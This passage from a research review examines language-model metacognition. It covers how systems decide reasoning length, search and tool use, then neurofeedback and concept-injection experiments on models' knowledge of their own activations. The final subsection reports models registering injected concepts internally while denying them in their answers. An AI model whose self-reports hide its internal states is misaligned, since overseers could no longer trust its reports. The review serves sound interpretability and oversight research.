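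Even a successful double dissociation would only separate a model's confidence from how the model uses it. The confidence could still come from a first-order process, and Kumaran and colleagues allow that it may arise directly from generating the answer. They also found that the confidence a model stated in a separate pass helped predict abstention even after accounting for its answer probabilities, although stated confidence predicted correctness less well than those probabilities did. Abstention therefore seems to depend on something besides the strength of the leading answer, but this could still be a cue from the question.

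## Control of reasoning effort, retrieval and tool use

Systems in practical use make choices much like those in the betting and abstention games. An assistant answering a question has to decide how long to reason, whether to search the web, whether to call a calculator or another program, and when to stop. Extra steps take time and money, and some make the answer worse.

The language model doesn't necessarily make these choices. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and runs the loop. A harness can cut off the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens or search on every question, so the system can look well regulated even if the model monitors nothing. An experimenter has to know which part of the system made a sensible choice before treating it as evidence about the model.

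### When another step is worth its cost

In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard rule for deciding whether to take another step before acting, a kind of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. An agent takes the step if the expected gain outweighs the time and other resources it uses, and acts when no further step meets that condition.

Suppose a model has a 0.70 chance of answering a question correctly from memory and a 0.90 chance after a search. Suppose also that the user would accept a 0.10 lower chance of a correct answer to avoid the delay and fee of searching. Searching raises the chance by 0.20, so the model should search. If the chance from memory were 0.85, searching would add only 0.05, and the model should answer from memory. The two options are equally good when the chance from memory is 0.80.

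*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) restates the rule in general terms. An agent has beliefs b, and a computation c would change them to b′. The value of the computation is

VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

where U(a | b) is the expected value of action a given beliefs b, and E averages over the beliefs that c might produce. A computation that can't change the action gains nothing, so there is no point in rechecking 47 × 86 if the model will print 4042 whatever the check finds.

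To apply the rule, a model needs to estimate its own chance of success, the reliability of the search and the cost. Only the first estimate is self-knowledge. A model that puts its chance at 0.85 when it is 0.70 will skip a search that would have been worthwhile, and the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured would lead to many such mistakes. But a model can also skip the search if it correctly estimates its chance at 0.70 but wrongly estimates that searching succeeds only 75 per cent of the time, or if its estimates don't affect its choice.

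Finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, as *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains, so practical methods often look only one step ahead. These methods can undervalue a step that helps only later. For example, a search that returns a list of links doesn't improve the answer until the agent opens one, so an agent that counted only the immediate gain would never run such a search.

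*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same weighing of benefits and drawbacks to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It covers reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results, and notes that some of these steps have effects outside the agent. A tool may change something on the screen as well as return information, so the drawbacks of a step can include effects that are hard to undo.

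### How long to think

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tests whether models write too much or too little. Half of the benchmark consists of simple queries that ordinary models answer well. Reasoning models write hundreds of tokens on these and score about the same as ordinary models or lower. The other half consists of problems on which models do worse if they don't reason. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two halves' scores, so a model with 0.9 on one half and 0.1 on the other gets 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.5.

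Under the metareasoning rule, how long a model should think depends on how much more thinking would help, which does not always increase with the difficulty of the problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, on multiplying numbers of various lengths. The model always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits, however long it thought, and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve, so extra thinking helped little on either the easiest or the hardest products. On several problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as the reasoning got longer.

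The same point applies when a system has to divide a budget among problems. Suppose it has 3,000 tokens left for three problems, with these chances of success:

| Problem | No extra tokens | 1,000 more | 2,000 more | 3,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Middling | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Nearly hopeless | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Splitting the tokens evenly between the problems gives an average of 1.59 correct answers, while giving them all to the problem of medium difficulty gives 1.72. Giving the most tokens to the hardest problem would waste nearly all of them.

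*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what characters in a story believe. Errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three benchmarks. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which wrong responses used 225 per cent more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418 per cent more often, or about 60 per cent more often per token. Wang and colleagues call this "underthinking" because the models abandon lines of reasoning too early. A model can therefore write a very long response and still give each idea too little thought.

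Harder questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so difficulty could partly explain a difference in accuracy between long and short reasoning. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) controls for difficulty by comparing several attempts at the same question. Harder questions did need longer reasoning on average, but shorter attempts at the same question did better. Either long reasoning introduces errors, or an attempt that has gone wrong takes longer to finish. In both cases, a harness could improve results by running several attempts and favouring the short ones, without the model having to assess itself.

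The model also has to choose an approach to a problem. Oh and Gobet cite a finding by Luo and colleagues that models which start with a poor approach lose nearly 20 per cent of their performance and seldom recover. Oh and Gobet argue that systems should assess a problem before generating anything, which most current designs don't do.

### Learning when to stop

A developer can build the metareasoning rule into training. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* rewards a chain of thought z for a question x with right answer y according to

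R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × length(z)

The first two terms measure how much the chain of thought raises the log probability of the right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.0002, a chain of 500 tokens has a penalty of 0.10. The reward is then about 0.15 if the chain raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.90, but about −0.04 if the probability was already 0.85 and rises to 0.90. Oh and Gobet report that models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easier problems and longer ones for harder problems.

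Because the reward uses the logarithm of the probability, it favours long reasoning on nearly hopeless problems more than a user who counts right answers would want. A chain that raises the probability of a right answer from 0.01 to 0.05 gains 1.61 before any penalty for reasoning, over six times as much as one that raises it from 0.70 to 0.90, though it adds only four right answers in a hundred instead of twenty.

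The reward depends on the right answer, which the model doesn't have after training. It has to rely on whatever predicted a useful chain of thought during training, which could be the type of question, the progress of the reasoning or something else. The developer chose the penalty for each token, and the trained model's policy reflects that choice.

In *Re-FORC*, Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2025) leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a small adapter to forecast how much reward a given number of further tokens would bring. The system can stop when the forecast gain per token falls below a chosen threshold. This used up to 26 per cent less computation than a fixed cutoff for the same accuracy. The forecasts improved as the reasoning got longer, which suggests that the adapter uses information about the attempt as well as the question.

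When Zabounidis and colleagues used the forecasts to allocate computation, accuracy at the largest budget was on average 9.9 percentage points higher than with confidence-based methods. The rule depends on whether further reasoning would help, which confidence in the current answer doesn't measure. A model that is 50 per cent sure may be one step from a proof or completely stuck, and it should continue only in the first case. The adapter does the monitoring, but whoever sets the cost per token ultimately decides when the model stops.

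### Whether to search

A model can search when it doesn't need to, or fail to search when it does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and searching gives a 0.90 chance of success but deducts 0.10 points. If the model's chance of answering correctly from memory is 0.30, failing to search loses 0.50 points on average. If that chance is 0.95, searching loses 0.15 points on average, of which 0.05 comes from results that mislead the model. In this example, a missed search loses more than three times as much as a needless one, but a score based on the share of right decisions counts both mistakes equally.

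Models also have two reasons to search. No model could have learned the answer to "Who won yesterday's match?" in training, while the need to search for "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" depends on what the particular model knows. Words such as "yesterday" and "latest" would identify many questions of the first kind, so a model can handle them well with very little self-knowledge.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, tested whether models search when they need to. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 300 queries, half from common facts, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and half from recent news. The correct decision was to search for the news and answer the rest from memory. Llama-3-8B decided correctly on 63 per cent of queries, and on 76 per cent with MeCo, a method that reads the model's activations. Fitting a threshold to the probability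 of the model's "yes", which doesn't require reading activations, gave 75 per cent, a difference of at most three decisions.

The queries mostly test whether a model can recognise news. Their answer key is also the same for every model, which can penalise a model for knowing more. GPT-4-Turbo scored 84 per cent, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 86. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4-Turbo having more recent information and so searching less often. If they are right, GPT-4-Turbo didn't need some of the searches it was marked down for skipping. A fair test would first measure what each model can answer unaided, as Ackerman did for delegation.

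### Whether to call a tool

MeCo is mainly a method for deciding when a model should use tools. Given a query, the model outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it needs outside help, followed by a short explanation. To build a probe, Li and colleagues collected activations under paired instructions, one meant to elicit strong metacognition and the other weak, and found the direction in which the two sets differed most consistently. The probe scores the first word of the model's answer. Correct "yes" answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones, while correct "no" answers tend to score lower than incorrect ones. The system decides whether to follow the answer by comparing its score with a threshold, fitted separately for "yes" and "no".

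This table gives the percentage of correct decisions on Metatool, a benchmark of 1,040 queries, when the prompt contained no examples:

| Model | Model's own answer | Threshold on probability of "yes" | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3 | 62.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.8 | 73.7 | 79.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.5 | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.8 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 77.7 | 77.1 | 81.2 |
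| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 86.0 | 85.0 | 86.5 |

The probe clearly beats the simple threshold for the two Llama models before fine-tuning. Their activations therefore contain information about the right decision that the probability of "yes" doesn't capture. The advantage is smaller for Mistral, and for Llama when the prompt includes reasons and examples.

It is less clear that this information concerns the model's own abilities. The fine-tuned models learned from 4,000 queries and responses that GPT-4-Turbo had written. Llama could learn from these examples which queries GPT-4-Turbo judged to need a tool, but not what Llama itself could do. Training on them still raised Llama-3-8B's score by 22 points. Much of the benchmark must therefore depend on features of the query that are the same for every model, such as whether it asks to book a flight, which any model needs a tool to do.

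The learned policy also transferred badly. On a new set of queries whose prompts offered one particular tool, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 80.3 per cent before fine-tuning to 61.0 per cent after. MeCo raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 70.3 per cent, with thresholds fitted to other queries of the same type. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether better decisions led to better final answers, which also depend on whether the model uses the tool properly.

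In MeCo, the model produces an answer and a pattern of activations, and a fixed procedure determines how to use them. The probe may detect the model's self-assessment, in which case MeCo compensates for the model's failure to use that signal to control its own behavior. If the probe instead detects a feature of the query, MeCo is only a good classifier of requests that runs inside a language model.

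### A second model as the regulator

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models for Nelson and Narens's two levels. The object level is a reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion parameters that works on the problem, and the meta-level is a smaller model with 1.5 or 3 billion.

Before the reasoning starts, the small model lists the problem's givens, goal and constraints, then rates it easy, medium or hard. The rating determines how the large model will reason and how many steps it may take. During the reasoning, a program counts certain words. Many uses of "let" or "assume" trigger a check for errors of fact or calculation, and many uses of "wait" or "alternatively" trigger a check for loops and aimless changes of strategy. If neither check has run for some time, the program runs both. When the small model finds a fault, the program inserts the small model's advice into the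 large model's chain of thought by forcing the next tokens. Once the large model reaches its step limit, the program inserts a sentence stating that the thinking is over, and the model has to answer.

On three sets of mathematics problems, adding the 3B regulator raised the 14B model's average accuracy from 84.0 to 87.0 per cent and cut its token use from 5,691 to 3,941 per problem. Part of the accuracy gain comes from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 64.4 to 70.0 per cent, but that set has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to fewer than two problems. Training the 14B model by reinforcement learning to stop early, instead of adding the regulator, cut token use more, to 3,194 per problem, but raised average accuracy only to 84.7 per cent.

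Dong and colleagues also removed each stage in turn:

| System (14B model, 1.5B regulator) | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model alone | 94.2% | 2,129 | 93.5% | 3,844 |
| Full Meta-R1 | 95.9% | 691 | 94.5% | 2,903 |
| Without planning | 95.7% | 983 | 94.2% | 3,307 |
| Without checks during reasoning | 94.5% | 650 | 93.8% | 2,770 |
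| Without the forced stop | 95.8% | 971 | 94.4% | 3,096 |

Without the checks, the system loses most of its accuracy gain but saves slightly more tokens. The savings come from planning and the forced stop, which both depend on a difficulty rating the small model makes before the large model starts writing. Only the checks respond to how the attempt is going, and they use the written reasoning, which anyone could read.

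Dong and colleagues argue that current reasoning models lack a dedicated meta-level and need an external one. Their results show that outside regulation can help, but not that the large model had no monitoring of its own. The combined system, Meta-R1, fits Nelson and Narens's description fairly well, since one part carries information about the other and changes what it does. But the system provides little evidence about the large model's self-knowledge, because the regulation comes from a separate part.

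### Effort that rises with difficulty

Reasoning models usually write more about harder questions. They could be detecting when they are struggling, or they could have learned that certain kinds of question go with long reasoning, as a student learns that a geometry proof takes a page. In the second case, the amount of reasoning depends on the kind of question, and the model doesn't need to assess its own work.

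Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model's activations predict the length of its reasoning before the reasoning begins. They trained probes to predict this length from activations recorded at the marker where the reasoning starts, using mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. The predicted and actual lengths correlated at more than 0.8 for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

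Subtracting the average activations for the easiest problems from the averages for each harder level gave four vectors that pointed in almost exactly the same direction and got longer with difficulty. Adding a small multiple of their average lengthened the reasoning, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning, without changing the length of the final answer. The vector works partly by changing the probability of the token that ends the reasoning. Shorter reasoning usually lowered accuracy, while moderate steering towards longer reasoning raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

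This is good evidence that the network has a signal that helps control effort. Sheng and colleagues describe it as planning, but they built the vector from differences between questions, so it may represent how hard a question looks. Small outside models can judge that too. The 1.5B and 3B regulators in Meta-R1 rated problem difficulty roughly correctly, though they drew the boundaries between levels poorly. As with Yax and colleagues' consistency signal, a useful control would be to test whether another model's activations predict the length equally well.

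Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) show in *Performative Thinking?* how the length of a model's reasoning can follow difficulty without the model having any general sense of difficulty. They trained a transformer from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Before giving each path, the model had to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so the number of steps A* needs gave an exact measure of the problem's difficulty. All 500,000 training mazes came from the same generation method.

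On new mazes generated in the same way, the model found a correct path 80 per cent of the time, and the length of its working roughly tracked the number of steps A* needed. On mazes generated by a different method, this correlation disappeared. On grids with no walls, the model solved 5 of 100 problems and sometimes wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's chain of thought depends on how close the problem is to the training data. Their experiment doesn't establish this for large reasoning models, because their model had learned to copy one algorithm and had no training in how long to think. Its long output when it fails on an empty grid may only be a breakdown. The experiment does show that a match between length and difficulty on familiar problems is weak evidence of monitoring. Palod and colleagues also suggest that methods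 for shortening chains of thought may rest on a mistaken premise, but a shorter chain that reaches the same answer saves money whatever its length reflects.

A learned response to the question can even be the best available policy. Oh and Gobet describe a model of human strategy choice in which a person learns from experience which way of thinking suits which type of problem. The person follows the metareasoning rule quite well using only the type of problem to choose. By contrast, in another model they describe, a person searching memory decides whether to continue based on a feeling of knowing, which depends on how the search is going.

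*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes five measures for agents and has the same ambiguity. It lists adjusting how long an agent works to a task's difficulty as a sign of context sensitivity, and regulating computation according to estimated difficulty as a sign of metacognitive monitoring. An evaluator who sees only that an agent works longer on hard tasks could count this as evidence of either.

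To separate the explanations, an experimenter could change what a model knows while leaving the question as it is. Suppose the model can search, and the experimenter counts how often it does:

| Change | If searching is a response to the question | If searching depends on what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the model the answer | Stays the same | Falls |
| Remove the answer from the model | Stays the same | Rises |
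| Make the question look more obscure | Rises | Stays the same |

Park and colleagues' invented events would suit this design. The experimenter would teach the model half of them and check whether it searched mainly for the other half. Teaching should use different wording from the test, and the model should also see questions about the untaught events without answers. Otherwise it could search less just because a question looked familiar. None of the experiments on effort, search or tools described here made this change.

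The length of reasoning needs more careful interpretation, since a model that has learned an answer may stop sooner simply because it reaches the answer sooner. Sheng and colleagues' probe can avoid this problem because it predicts the length before any reasoning. If teaching the model the answer lowered the predicted length, the signal would depend on the model's knowledge, not just on the question. It could still come from a first-order process, for example if an easily retrieved answer directly raised the probability of ending the reasoning.

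Another test, which Upreti and colleagues propose, uses unsolvable problems. A model that responds to apparent difficulty should reason longest on these, while one that estimates how much more thinking would help should give up early. An experimenter could also make the search engine less reliable without changing the questions or what the model knows. If the model searched less for facts it had learned, but just as often when searches stopped helping, its choices would depend on what it knows but not on how much a search would help.

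## Experiments on activations: knowledge of internal states

To check a statement such as "I am wavering between 4042 and 4032", an experimenter has to know the model's internal state without relying on the model's own report. In neurofeedback experiments, the experimenter measures a property of the activations and asks the model to predict or change it. In concept injection, the experimenter alters the activations and asks the model whether it notices anything.

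### Predicting labels made from activations

Neurofeedback comes from neuroscience. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a person tries to enlarge a circle on a screen. A classifier sets the circle's size from the person's brain activity, but nobody tells the person how. People learn by trial and error to produce the activity that enlarges the circle.

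Ji-An and colleagues adapted the method for language models in 2025. They used short first-person sentences about morally acceptable and unacceptable acts, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her. They recorded a model's activations on each sentence and trained a probe to tell the two kinds apart. They sorted the probe's scores into two groups, labelled 0 and 1, so each label described the model's activations rather than the sentence. In a new conversation, they showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label another. In a second version, the labels came from a principal component, a direction along which the activations vary especially widely, so they did not depend on human judgements of morality.

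Models can predict these labels well above chance, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that models monitor their activations. Singh and colleagues object that a model could succeed just by associating one label with kind acts and the other with cruel ones. To test this, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The new probe still picked out a direction in the activations, but the direction no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. A model able to read its activations could in principle still report this direction, yet the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

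For the second version, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the input embeddings, the vectors a network looks up for each token before its first layer. They averaged these over the sentence, so the classifier had no information about word order. Given the same number of labelled examples as the model, the classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

In 2026, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had a model predict an internal state closer to wavering between two answers. For example, the model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt contains evidence that it is Rome. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the measurements into three groups, and had the model predict the group after seeing 30 labelled examples. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France"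 and "Rome", so it had no access to the misleading evidence and no indication that there was a conflict.

| Strength to predict | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, remembered answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, answer in the prompt | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, remembered answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, answer in the prompt | 42% | 50% |

Random guessing would score 33 per cent. The classifier may have relied on how common the names are, since models recall facts about common names more reliably. The classifier trained on up to 450 examples instead of 30, so the comparison shows that the names contain enough information to predict the groups, but not that the model used this information.

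Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer, and the model's predictions changed in the expected direction. Singh and colleagues reply that this would happen even if the model were predicting the group from the names, because the injection changes how the network represents one of those names.

These controls show that a model could have passed the original tests without access to its activations, but they are weaker evidence that models have no such access. A direction built from shuffled labels has no meaning, and a model might be able to report only meaningful states, just as people can report hunger but not the value of an arbitrary combination of their neurons.

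### Changing activations on request

Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether the model could control its activations. They asked it to write a new sentence that imitated label 0 or label 1, and the probe's score was higher when the model imitated label 1. Aoki and colleagues point out that the model could raise the score by writing about a kind act, which would change the activations of any model that processed the sentence.

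In a stricter version, the experimenters overwrote the model's reply with a fixed sentence, and the score still depended on which label the model was supposed to imitate. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the model was still planning a kind or cruel sentence while it processed the fixed one, and that the probe detected this plan.

Lindsey ran a similar test on Claude models. Each model had to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey measured how closely the activations matched a vector for that word. In all the models, the match was closer when they were told to think about the word, but it was usually above the baseline even when they were told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling the model to do so. Mentioning in the prompt that someone often thinks about the word had a much weaker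 effect or none.

In Claude Opus 4.1, the match faded to the baseline by the last layer, so the model represented the word without moving towards writing it. Lindsey acknowledges that this may not require introspection. The prompt names the word, and telling the model to think about it may just mark it as worth attending to, as asking the model to write about it would.

Aoki and colleagues designed a test in which the text gives no clue to the target. The model has to write the same sentence on each of 50 turns. After each turn, it receives a score from 0 to 100 that a probe calculates from its activations, and it has to make the score as high as possible. In one condition, the score is higher when the probe classifies the activations as more positive in sentiment. In another it is lower, and in a third it is random. A model that can control its activations should move them in opposite directions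 in the first two conditions.

The experiment covered four Llama and Qwen models, five layers in each, and probes for sentiment, morality and truth. At each turn, the experimenters also had the model judge the sentence, for example as positive or negative, without adding the judgement to the conversation. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the activations or the judgements differed significantly in the expected direction. The effects were small, and more than half came from the sentiment test. At the middle layer, the sentiment readings rose over the session in all three conditions, even when the scores were random.

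Even the significant results may not reflect control, because the model also reads the scores as text. A run of high scores is good news, which might make the activations more positive without any effort by the model. If the probe rated the sentences as slightly positive at the start, the model would get higher scores in the first condition than in the second, and that alone could make the sentiment readings diverge. This would fit with the effects being concentrated in the sentiment test. An experimenter could check by showing the model scores from another session, which would be just as high but wouldn't depend on what the model did.

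Aoki and colleagues designed the test so that a clear success would demonstrate control of a hidden target. They say that failure doesn't show that models lack this ability. A model that could control some of its states might still not work out from 50 numbers which state the probe was measuring.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment starts with a vector for each of 50 words. To make the vector for "bread", Lindsey asked a model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. Injecting the vector v changes the activations h at one layer to

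h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. In the test, the prompt explains that researchers can inject thoughts into the model, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply.

An automatic judge counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, identified the concept, and met Lindsey's condition that the model report an injected thought before mentioning the concept. That condition excludes, for example, a reply in which the model denied detecting anything, mentioned amphitheatres mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

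Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. The false-alarm rate is therefore low but not necessarily zero, because a model with a rate of 3 per cent would have about a one in 20 chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials.

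The models often failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones made them ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. The results also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

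In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model wasn't told about injection. It read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this word, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, it more often said that it had meant to. Injecting the vector for a different word, or injecting the "bread" vector after the replaced answer, didn't have this effect.

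The model therefore seems to check the forced answer against its earlier activations. However, it may be checking whether "bread" fits what it read rather than whether it intended to say the word. Lindsey asked the model to copy out the sentence to test whether the injection had changed how the model read it. This makes a simple misreading less likely, but the model could still have linked the sentence to bread while remembering its exact words.

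### Bias towards "yes"

A model might report an injected thought only because the injection makes it more likely to say "yes". Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and the share of "yes" answers didn't rise.

The results are less clear in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment by Godet on Mistral-22B in which injection raised the probability of "yes" about equally for a question about injected thoughts and for the question of whether 1 + 1 = 3. But Godet later found that the model could detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers.

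In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 per cent. Neither gave a false alarm in its 30 or 50 trials without an injection. These rates aren't comparable with Claude's 20 per cent, because they exclude garbled replies and include reports that don't name the concept.

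Lederman and Mahowald also asked questions worded more like the one about injected thoughts. At many layers, a model with an injected thought said that another model had one as often as it said that it had one itself. At layer 30, Qwen did distinguish itself from the other model, but a strong injection still made it claim in 29 per cent of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agree in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often when asked whether it had an injected thought itself. Part of the effect is therefore a tendency to agree with strange questions like these, and a further effect specific to the model's own state appears only at some layers.

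### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald then looked at the wrong answers the models gave when they detected an injection but misidentified the concept. Qwen gave 4,733 of these, and 75 per cent were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21 per cent. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts. The models guessed typical words. If they had partial access to the concept, one would expect their mistakes to be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

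Three further experiments suggest that detecting an injection and naming the concept depend on different processes:

- The experimenters had the model's earlier reply consist of the concept word instead of "Ok". For Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 18 points but detection by at most 11, and it still caused no false alarms.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection changed little, but with injections in the later half of the network, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
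- They recorded when Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Most likely, the model first detects something unusual and then starts to guess. If the injection continues for long enough, it makes the model say the right word. Lindsey also finds it unsurprising that the model can name the concept, because injecting a concept tends to make the model talk about it anyway. A correct name therefore adds little to the evidence for introspection, even though Lindsey's scoring requires it.

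Some information about an injected concept may remain in the model without affecting its report. In an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the activations stored from earlier text still distinguished the injected concept from others after the injection had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an effect can persist without the model recognising it.

Which concept the experimenter injects affects whether a model detects it, even if the model can't identify it. Claude Opus 4.1 was best at detecting and identifying abstract concepts such as justice and betrayal. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, a classifier given only the concept vectors could separate frequently detected concepts from rarely detected ones with 76 per cent accuracy, after adjusting for the sizes of the two groups. Lederman and Mahowald's term for detection, "content-agnostic", therefore describes the models' reports better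 than their sensitivity.

### Concepts that arrive through the prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's internal state is unusual only in trials with an injection, so a model that detects anything unusual would score just as well as one that detects changes to its activations. To distinguish these abilities, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. In this condition, a model that specifically detects injections should not report one, while a model that detects anything unusual should.

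Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern. They very rarely reported an injection when nothing unusual had happened, and they detected a fair number of injections when the experimenters injected a concept. But both also often described the gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then allowed a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's results with two answer options but also failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, so its results neither support nor undermine the explanation.

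These results show that a report of an injected thought isn't good evidence of an injection. Their implications for monitoring are less clear. When a model has only two answers to choose from, "injected thought" may be a reasonable description of an obsession that came from the prompt. Singh and colleagues distinguish monitoring from knowing where a disturbance came from. A model could represent its own state correctly without knowing what caused it. It could also recognise an injection from some telltale pattern without representing its state at all.

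In the version with three answers, a model could identify the gaslight trials without introspection, because the gaslight text is in the prompt. A model that fails to identify them may have misunderstood the task or be strongly biased toward one answer, so its failure is weak evidence about how well it can monitor its activations.

Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey studied, because outsiders can't inject vectors into them. Lederman and Mahowald worked with open models too. Claude may share these weaknesses, but only someone with access to its activations can find out. Anthropic could run the gaslight condition on the models Lindsey used by adding one passage to the prompt.

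### The mechanism in Gemma

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, detects injected concepts. The experimenters injected concepts at layer 37 and broke the later computation down into *features*, units that each respond to a certain kind of content. Without an injection, features that the paper calls gates push the answer towards "no". An injection activates other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after it. These weaken the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

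Hundreds of thousands of features met the criteria for evidence carriers. Some were specific to the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept was granite. Others responded to interjections and abrupt changes of direction in informal writing. No small group of them was essential, but the gates had a large effect when the experimenters changed them directly:

| State of the network | Replies that report an injection |
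|---|---|
| Concept injected | 39.5% |
| Concept injected, but gates reset to their normal values | 10.1% |
| Nothing injected, but gates set to the values they have under injection | Up to 25.1% |

Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the experimenters supplied the opening words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the model completed the sentence with the right concept 57.7 per cent of the time before the reset and 46.2 per cent after it. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting an injected thought and naming it are largely separate abilities.

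The circuit also does more than bias Gemma towards answering "yes". If a vector only pushed the answer towards "yes", the opposite vector would push it towards "no". The experimenters took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, injected the difference between the two vectors, and then injected its opposite. For 23 per cent of the pairs, Gemma reported an injection both times. The size of the vectors didn't explain which concepts Gemma detected either. This counts against the rule Singh and colleagues imagined, that a model reports tampering whenever its activations exceed a certain size.

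The circuit still might not represent the model's own state. Many gates respond to text that comes just before or inside a negative answer, so they may represent something like "the answer is no" rather than "my processing is normal". Odd content could then weaken the model's habit of answering "no" without any second-order process. But if the habit were completely general, injections should also produce false "yes" answers to unrelated questions, and Lindsey found that they didn't. The circuit must therefore depend partly on the question. Lederman and Mahowald's questions about hands and cows also suggest this.

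The gaslight prompt could help here, since Singh and colleagues tested it on Gemma, among other models. An experimenter could measure the gates while Gemma reads the prompt. If the gates weakened as much as they do under injection, the circuit would be responding to unusual content from any source. If they stayed strong but the model still reported an injection, the false reports would have to come from another part of the network.

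### Models that detect more than they report

Models may register an injection and still deny it. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which Qwen and Llama answered "no", converting the activations at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed it. On unrelated questions, an injection lowered this ratio, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the increase.

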